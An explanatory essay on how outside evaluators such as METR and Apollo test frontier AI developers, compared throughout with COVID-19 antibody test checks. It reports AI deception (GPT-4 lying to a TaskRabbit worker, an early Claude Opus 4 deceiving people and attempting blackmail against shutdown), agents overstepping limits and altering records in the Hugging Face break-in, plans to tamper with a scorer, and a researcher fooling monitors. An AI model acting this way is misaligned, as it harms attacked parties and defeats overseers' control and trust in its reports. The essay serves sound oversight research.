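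The team had no reference test to compare the products with. "We do not have a gold standard yet for COVID-19 serology testing," said Alexander Marson, one of its leaders, in an announcement by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2020). The researchers therefore reported how often each test was positive in confirmed patients at each stage of the illness, without claiming to know how often it should have been positive.

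Cohen (2020) reported their results for CNN on April 28 in *Coronavirus antibody tests have "really terrible" accuracy, researcher says*. On May 4 the FDA gave manufacturers 10 business days to apply for emergency authorization and submit their validation data. Tests from manufacturers that failed to do so could be removed from the market, according to CNBC's *FDA tightens rules on coronavirus antibody tests after accuracy concerns* (2020).

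The FDA did not credit the California team. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* (Shah and Shuren, 2020) attributed the decision to the growing number of authorized tests and to new validation data, including the government's own work at the National Cancer Institute, which had already sent the FDA results for 13 kits. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, noted that a House subcommittee had also been investigating. The evidence therefore shows only that the comparison came before the new rules, and the FDA would probably have tightened its rules without it. In February 2021, two FDA officials called the March 2020 policy "flawed", and CNN reported that they admitted it had let many poor tests onto the market.

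### Which kind do AI evaluators resemble?

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes its own account of which dangers it tested for and why it considers the release acceptable. A third-party evaluator checks some part of that account, much as the California team checked the accuracy of COVID-19 tests on the market.

The best-known evaluators have different specialties. METR measures time horizons and also assesses whether people could lose control of AI agents. Apollo Research looks for *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims or misleads the people overseeing it. SecureBio works on biological risks, such as a model helping someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Transluce builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave, including software that searches long records of their work. Redwood Research studies *AI control*, the design of safeguards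 that should hold even if a model tries to defeat them.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations or risk assessments, but it does accept free access to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Refusing payment is METR's own rule, not a requirement for outside evaluators. The rule removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still depends on the developer for future access.

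METR depends on developers' permission for most of its evaluations. It lists 15 evaluation reports dated between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run them. These three are the closest match to the antibody comparison, because METR could get the models without asking the developers.

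The most useful time to test an AI model is before its release, when outsiders have no access of their own. A model can do damage even before then, and nobody can recall it once its weights are public. Waiting until an antibody test was on sale to evaluate it was acceptable because the FDA could order a bad product off the market.

The Seattle team also lacked permission, but it had the swabs and could test them anyway, whereas an AI evaluator has nothing to test if a developer refuses it access.

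AI models are also harder to test than antibody kits. Unlike a kit, a model may deliberately do worse if it recognizes a test, or cheat to get a better score. It may also score poorly only because the testers gave it bad tools or instructions. Like the California team, AI evaluators have no gold standard. They also have no equivalent of the old blood samples, which gave the team at least one set of answers that nobody could dispute.

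### How an outside evaluation proceeds

An evaluation starts with a *threat model*, a specific account of how harm could come about. "AI might be dangerous" is too vague to test. In early 2026 at Anthropic, for example, METR examined whether an AI agent might switch off the software that monitors it.

The evaluator and developer then agree on what the evaluator will see, how long it will have access, and what it may publish. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its reports to the developer for review and approval, so the developer already had control over what METR could publish about its findings before testing began.

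The evaluator then runs tests, reviews documents, or does both. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside the company with access to its internal systems, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The researcher posed as a misbehaving AI model and tried to get past the monitoring software. In a document review, the evaluator reads the developer's risk assessment and judges whether the evidence supports its conclusions. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models this way, in October 2025 and March 2026.

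The evaluator must then judge what the results mean, because the raw results can mislead. The METR researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private. Current models do much of their planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read. METR concluded that Anthropic would have caught the attempts almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

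Before publication, the developer may ask the evaluator to remove confidential information. Some of these redactions protect the public, since a detailed account of how to defeat a company's monitors would help an attacker. Others may only protect the company from embarrassment, and readers can rarely tell the two kinds apart. The evaluator then publishes its report, which is sometimes a summary of a longer private one.

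Evaluators have started to agree on rules for this process. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November mentions that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. They also contributed to STREAM, which sets out what companies should publish to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

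### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can find out depends largely on its access to the company. The levels below are ordered from least to most access, though a real agreement may combine several.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can check | Example from METR's work |
|---|---|---|
| A public model | What any user could make the model do | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, 2025 |
| A model before release | Dangerous abilities, before customers have them | GPT-4, 2023 |
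| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model cheated or held back | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Answers from the developer | Whether something hidden makes the results misleading | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Internal models and company information | How the company uses and monitors AI that outsiders cannot see | Frontier Risk Report, 2026 |
| A place inside the company | Whether safeguards survive a deliberate attack | Anthropic's monitors, 2026 |

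The GPT-5 evaluation shows why the middle levels matter. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August explains that METR had an AI system review GPT-5's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The review found many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, a possibility METR could not have ruled out from the scores alone.

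OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to show whether METR's measurements could be misleading. The answers made METR more confident in its results, but they are weaker evidence than records METR could inspect itself, because METR has to trust that OpenAI answered truthfully and completely.

### From GPT-4 to whole companies

METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire money or other resources, and avoid being shut down. The team built software that let the model take actions, then gave it tasks it would need to complete to do these things.

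By OpenAI's account at the time, the versions tested could not do these things. In one exercise, though, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The finding of no danger was limited because the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and did not test the final version that OpenAI released.

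METR's next listed report, on GPT-4o, came almost a year and a half later, in August 2024. Reports then became more frequent, and most covered one or two models around the time of release. This schedule suits AI less well than a product like an antibody test, which can do little harm before anyone buys it, because a company may deploy a model internally long before launching it.

METR says the GPT-5 evaluation inspired it to assess risk across the whole industry. It would examine each company "as an entity" by asking what all of the company's AI systems could do under its existing safeguards. It could repeat this at intervals, whether or not the company was about to release anything. METR ran its first such assessment in early 2026.

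### The Frontier Risk Report

The developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the results on May 19. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information on what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how rapid progress was.

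The threat model was a *rogue deployment*, a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR used the categories of a criminal investigation, asking what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards (opportunity).

To judge whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It also asked the companies how they used agents. It found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need if people were looking for it.

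To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, so its findings are harder to dismiss as products of a contrived test.

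The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The best models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so reading that reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard. The companies' monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour. But the monitors varied in quality, and the exercise at Anthropic had shown that a skilled attacker could disable or fool them.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months as models improved. It later investigated July's Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI. The incident shows that agents also overstepped their limits outside METR's tests, but it doesn't confirm the forecast, because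 escaping from a test is different from running undetected inside a company.

In one respect, METR's report is closer to the Seattle study than to the antibody comparison. METR was looking for signs of a danger that nobody had a duty to look for, in a place outsiders normally can't see, rather than checking a claim about a product. But the Seattle team collected its own samples, while METR obtained its evidence from inside the companies with the consent of the companies it was assessing.

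METR disclosed in detail what that consent had cost. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But they had other protections:

- Any company could withdraw without public notice, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR noted this explicitly only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
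- Companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits in response, to correct errors or add information.

Because companies had the right to withdraw, a reader who sees four names cannot tell whether a fifth started the process and left, and no later disclosure can fix this. The four that stayed may also be the ones with the least to hide. This does not undermine METR's finding that agents could start a rogue deployment, because any missing companies could only have added to the risk. It weakens the reassuring half of METR's conclusion more, since that half applies only to the companies that stayed.

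METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the report. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details had been removed. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its tests, whereas anyone who doubted the antibody results could look up how each test had performed and how many samples each figure was based on.

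METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It required a fairly strong reason to object to a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

The California team also accepted help from companies whose products it tested. Four manufacturers, including the maker of the DecomBio test, donated kits for its study. Whitman and colleagues thanked them in the acknowledgements and published every product's results by name, including DecomBio's false-positive rate of 10.3%. If the manufacturer had taken offence and stopped donating, the team could have bought the next kit. METR, which was already planning a second round of assessments for late 2026, can't buy access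 to a developer's internal models, so it would need the developers' cooperation again.

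## What have evaluators' findings changed?

Evaluators have changed how AI developers test their models and write about risk. But none of the cases below shows a developer cancelling or delaying a release because of an outside evaluator's findings. The changes are easier to trace than those of 2020, when the FDA tightened its antibody rules without crediting the California team. AI developers sometimes publish an evaluator's review beside their own report, or list the recommendations they followed. Most of this evidence comes from the developer and the evaluator, though, and both have reasons to present the arrangement as a success.

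### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic let Apollo Research test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming. The early version deceived people so often when deception would help it reach a goal that Apollo advised against deploying it publicly or internally, according to Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in the early version Apollo tested and in other early versions. It attributed most of the problem to the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions from whoever had configured it, and said it had largely fixed this in the final model.

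By that account, Apollo confirmed a fault that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic is the only source for the order of events, though METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) offers some support. METR asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots and what the company had done to remove it. The question shows that Anthropic had recorded deceptive behaviour in early versions, but not that it noticed the behaviour before Apollo did.

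The released model still misbehaved in tests. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the system card's finding of "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions", including attempts to blackmail people who seemed about to shut the model down. Anthropic released it with stricter protections than before, but these were meant to stop people from stealing the weights or using "jailbreaks", tricks that get around a model's safeguards. So they are poor evidence that Anthropic acted on Apollo's advice.

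This case counts as documented use because Anthropic published the advice. Without Apollo, the company would probably have released the same model on the same day, and the public would not have known that an outsider had judged one version unfit to deploy. Newman and colleagues argue that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. Apollo could advise Anthropic but had no power like the FDA's to take a bad antibody test off the market.

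### Seventeen recommendations on OpenAI's tests

The best example of an acknowledged change involves gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models whose weights OpenAI released in 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone who downloads the models can train them further, for example to remove their safeguards or make them better at something dangerous. OpenAI tried to anticipate this with *malicious fine-tuning*, in which its researchers trained the larger model as an attacker might, then tested what it could do.

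METR reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, several of them about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find and fix problems in laboratory procedures. According to METR (2025), an error in ProtocolQA would matter more than an error in the other biology tests, because ProtocolQA alone could determine whether the next model counted as "High", a danger level in OpenAI's frontier safety policy. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, was close to High and had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA.

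OpenAI reported in the model card, its published description of the models, that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. It gave METR its reasons for not adopting the other eight. An appendix to the card lists both groups. Developers rarely publish the recommendations they reject from outside reviewers, and this list lets other experts judge whether OpenAI's reasons were good.

The count of nine doesn't show how much the advice improved the tests, since one correction to a decisive test could matter more than several small ones. It also concerns only the evidence for the release. OpenAI had a method before METR reviewed it, and METR says the final experiments also reflected advice from "other external reviewers". Without METR, OpenAI would probably still have run malicious fine-tuning and published the models, but with tests that were weaker in some respects.

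METR's timing helped, because it commented while OpenAI could still change its experiments and before anyone could download the weights. The California team compared antibody kits that people were already buying, so its results could only lead to corrections afterwards.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic began publishing reports that argue, from tests and other evidence, that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations that the company might later have under its frontier safety policy. It covered *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review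 and a review by METR.

Anthropic's case had three main claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed with the claim about unreliability and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. A model could act on a harmful thought without leaving a trace in its chain of thought if the thought was simple enough not to need writing down. METR considered this unlikely in practice, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

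Some of METR's objections were to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness to simple jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence of how well a model can do a complex task. Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people give weak models fewer opportunities. METR answered that such a model might hide its abilities until a better moment.

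METR found no "critical" issues, meaning ones that would probably change the conclusion. An earlier draft of its review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the remaining 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic answered some of those in calls and letters rather than by editing its report.

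METR identifies one specific revision that followed its advice. It had asked Anthropic to summarize some confidential evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The final report says that Anthropic gave METR some details of how the two versions differed and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Readers still could not see this evidence themselves.

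The grade for the 2025 review is "documented use." Anthropic came close to acknowledging the revisions by publishing an account of them, but METR wrote that account. It is also hard to know how many of the objections Anthropic would have heard anyway, because its own stress-testing team was reviewing the report at the same time.

METR reviewed another sabotage report in March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again found some of the supporting claims weak. METR was most concerned about *evaluation awareness*. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good results may overstate how well it behaves. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

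This time METR published two reviews, one of the report Anthropic sent it on February 11 and one of a revised version from March 3. METR expected the public report to change along the same lines. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what METR thought before Anthropic could respond, and METR recommends reading the earlier review.

METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to consider this evidence, but a reviewer can't have it before a release, when a review would be most useful.

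### The right conclusion for the wrong reasons

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

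Much of the trouble was with a survey in which Anthropic asked its staff how they used the model. METR thought the results gave little information about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

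METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. AI might greatly speed up research long before that point, which could also be dangerous. Six months later, METR reported such a speedup at Anthropic.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of information that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other measures that might give earlier warning of faster progress.

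METR again reviewed both the original text and Anthropic's planned changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised report, so its objections had probably led to changes in the text. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating, so the objections gave Anthropic no reason to change it. METR's account of the expected changes supports a grade of documented use. Without METR's review, readers would not have been warned that the argument for Anthropic's correct conclusion was weak.

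Anthropic's next risk report came out on August 14, 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR had warned in March that Anthropic's alignment tests might be missing bad behaviour, but the models had also become more capable since then, so the timing alone doesn't show that the warning led to the higher rating.

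It is less clear whether the rating for automated research changed. A security blogger's post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating stayed at "low", but METR's May review gives the February rating as "very low". The blogger also noticed that Anthropic expressed less confidence than before, because models were nearing the maximum score on its best tests.

### What METR and Redwood learned about the Hugging Face break-in

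The July 2026 break-in gave evaluators a different job, investigating incidents after they happened. On July 28 METR set out how independent researchers could investigate cases in which AI agents act against people's intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 such cases at major developers. METR wanted outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data.

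Within a month, three outsiders had investigated the break-in with OpenAI's consent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names them as METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* says the investigation lasted six days. They published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. OpenAI admitted them after METR's proposal, but the timing alone does not show that the proposal persuaded OpenAI.

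Hugging Face had already reconstructed the attack from its side. It recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between July 9 and 13, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that around 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The agents had also tried to alter their records to hide how they had completed tasks. These findings showed that hundreds of agents had worked together in an incident that had first looked like one persistent model cheating on a test.

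The investigators also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and not for answer keys, as might be assumed. Cotra's explanation, quoted in the newsletter Platformer, is that the agents were worried about the scorer. They started several ambitious projects to tamper with it or fool it, which were pointless because the scorer never checked the transcripts of what they had done.

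An automated search of the agents' records found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a human about the hacking. This may matter more to people designing safeguards than the number of agents involved, because a developer might have hoped that, with so many agents in contact, at least a few would report the hacking.

The investigation left some important events unexplained, including earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Its findings are therefore stronger on how the agents behaved during the attack than on how OpenAI came to train models that behaved this way.

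### Did OpenAI or lawmakers act on the investigation?

OpenAI's most visible response came too early to be a result of the report. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, OpenAI paused internal use of Astra, its next major model, wherever that use did not meet new, stricter security standards. Reuters reported the pause on August 7, nearly three weeks before METR and Redwood published their report. OpenAI's own investigation, the victim's anger or public worry could each explain the pause.

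Lawmakers had also begun to act before the report came out. At a hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the break-in to argue for a strong federal system of AI testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Six House members from both parties proposed another bill, which would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to a news report on the website of Lieu's office. They proposed it within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so METR's findings can't have caused it.

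On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the break-in and on similar incidents across the industry, according to METR's list of publications. This is documented use in a weak sense, since it shows that senators had METR's account but not that they relied on it. A Senate inquiry into OpenAI had begun earlier that month, about two weeks after the investigators published, but the timing alone doesn't show that their findings prompted it.

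The investigation would have been hard to replace. Without METR and Redwood, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its own agents and Hugging Face's view from outside. Common Dreams quotes two experts who wrote that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to examine the incident and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. In Seattle in 2020, by contrast, an authorized laboratory was ready within a week or two of the flu study's first positive result.

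In a three-week review in summer 2026, METR and Redwood staff found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that affected production safeguards, but the reviewers did not verify the fixes.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

On November 5, 2026, METR published two reports on Anthropic. One was the assessment that concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. The other reviewed what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August risk report.

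Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the assessment, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They worked there from August 12 to October 29. The company gave them data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and let them interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

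METR's main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate has a wider range because the index is only one piece of evidence and METR had doubts about it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

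An outsider could not have made this measurement, because Anthropic had not released several of the models it had trained. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold speedup in the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its own figure, 1.9, was higher because it included the newer models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, so METR mostly confirmed Anthropic's own estimate.

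METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this number was uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI's help.

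Staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. In informal polls on Slack, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because one person's higher output does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had made similar criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey in May.

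METR also gave reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the estimate would soon be too low if AI took over more of the research and sped it up further.

Scripps News reports some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team, though the group as a whole believed that the rate had doubled. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Zvi was surprised that they were surprised. The team's earlier doubts make it less likely that it simply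 found what it was looking for.

The assessment seems to have changed people's expectations. Mother Jones calls it the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm among people who work on AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, is among the alarmed and now expects AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027. But a sceptic of such scenarios objected that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's redactions leave readers who doubt the conclusion with little to check it against.

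### Anthropic's reply

METR was more critical of the August risk report. It compared the public version with a private one and with other confidential data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is more serious than the problem METR had found in May, because readers of the August report could not have known that the confidential data showed faster progress. A careful reader in May could have noticed that the survey was weak evidence.

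Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded for the company the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that METR had been completely free to reach them, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

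McCandlish also promised a report in the coming weeks that would give Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, assess where the company stood against its frontier safety policy, and announce new safety and security measures. The measures may be a response to METR's findings, but McCandlish did not say so. Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and may already have been planning both the analysis and the measures.

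Anthropic's most striking action during this period was chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. He published it on September 12, a month into the study and nearly eight weeks before METR's report. He had access to the company's data and did not need METR to tell him what it showed. Any effect of the assessment itself is more likely to come through people outside Anthropic, who previously had to take the company's word for how fast it was moving.

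The cases are listed here by grade of evidence, with my-or-anyone's best guess at the counterfactual in the last column.

| Grade | Finding | What followed | Probably without the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged change | Weaknesses in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | OpenAI incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations | The same release, with weaker tests |
| Acknowledged change | Flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI says it fixed those affecting production safeguards; nobody outside has verified this | Later discovery, or none |
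| Documented use | An early Claude Opus 4 was unfit to deploy, 2025 | Anthropic printed Apollo's advice and said it had already seen the problem | The same release |
| Documented use | Gaps in Anthropic's sabotage reports, 2025 and March 2026 | Anthropic revised its drafts, by METR's account | The same ratings, with weaker arguments |
| Documented use | Weak support for the rating on automated research, May 2026 | METR expected a revised report | The same rating, with no public warning about the argument |
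| Documented use | How and why agents attacked Hugging Face, August 2026 | METR's president gave testimony to the Senate | Only the two companies' accounts |
| Documented use | Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, November 2026 | A co-founder agreed with many of the conclusions and promised a report | Anthropic's own, slightly lower estimate |
| Sequence only | Alignment tests might miss bad behaviour, March 2026 | Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August | Possibly the same rating, since the models had improved |
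| No visible change | METR's other eight recommendations on gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI gave its reasons for not adopting them | The same tests |
| No visible change | Anthropic's August report understated acceleration, November 2026 | Anthropic promised its own analysis | No public sign of the difference |

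## Can evaluators be independent of the companies that admit them?

METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic show that evaluators can publish conclusions a developer might have preferred to keep private. But Anthropic had invited METR in and removed most of METR's best evidence before publication. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began programmes for *embedded evaluators*, whose staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. The new terms give some evaluators more freedom than before, but none could enter without the company's consent.

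### From a pledge to two programmes

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic as part of his call for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. A few days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

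The argument for admitting evaluators was that outside tests miss dangers in how a company uses its models internally. GovAI, an AI policy research group, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on September 21. The paper recommends that assessments start with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models pursue the goals they are meant to. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disputes.

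In private, the two companies asked for more control than their chief executives' promises suggested. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban had applied to whole organizations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

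Reuters' sources also said that by October 8 Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. Reuters published its story several days later, so public criticism of the story can't explain the change. Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said that the evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it had asked only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

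METR published its own proposals on October 14, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its programme the next day, too soon for the published proposals to have shaped the agreement, but METR may well have made the same requests during the negotiations.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' neural network architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*,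 which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

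These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's. METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when the programme began.

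SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore needs Anthropic's approval for its review while Anthropic is deciding whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier. SecureBio's staff cannot know, as they write, whether a harsh review would count against it.

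Anthropic defends its right to approve new evaluators' reports as a temporary measure while reviewers learn how its models work and build a working relationship with the company. Its concern about mistakes is reasonable, but it could also address that by commenting on a draft. The right to approve a report lets the company block correct findings as well.

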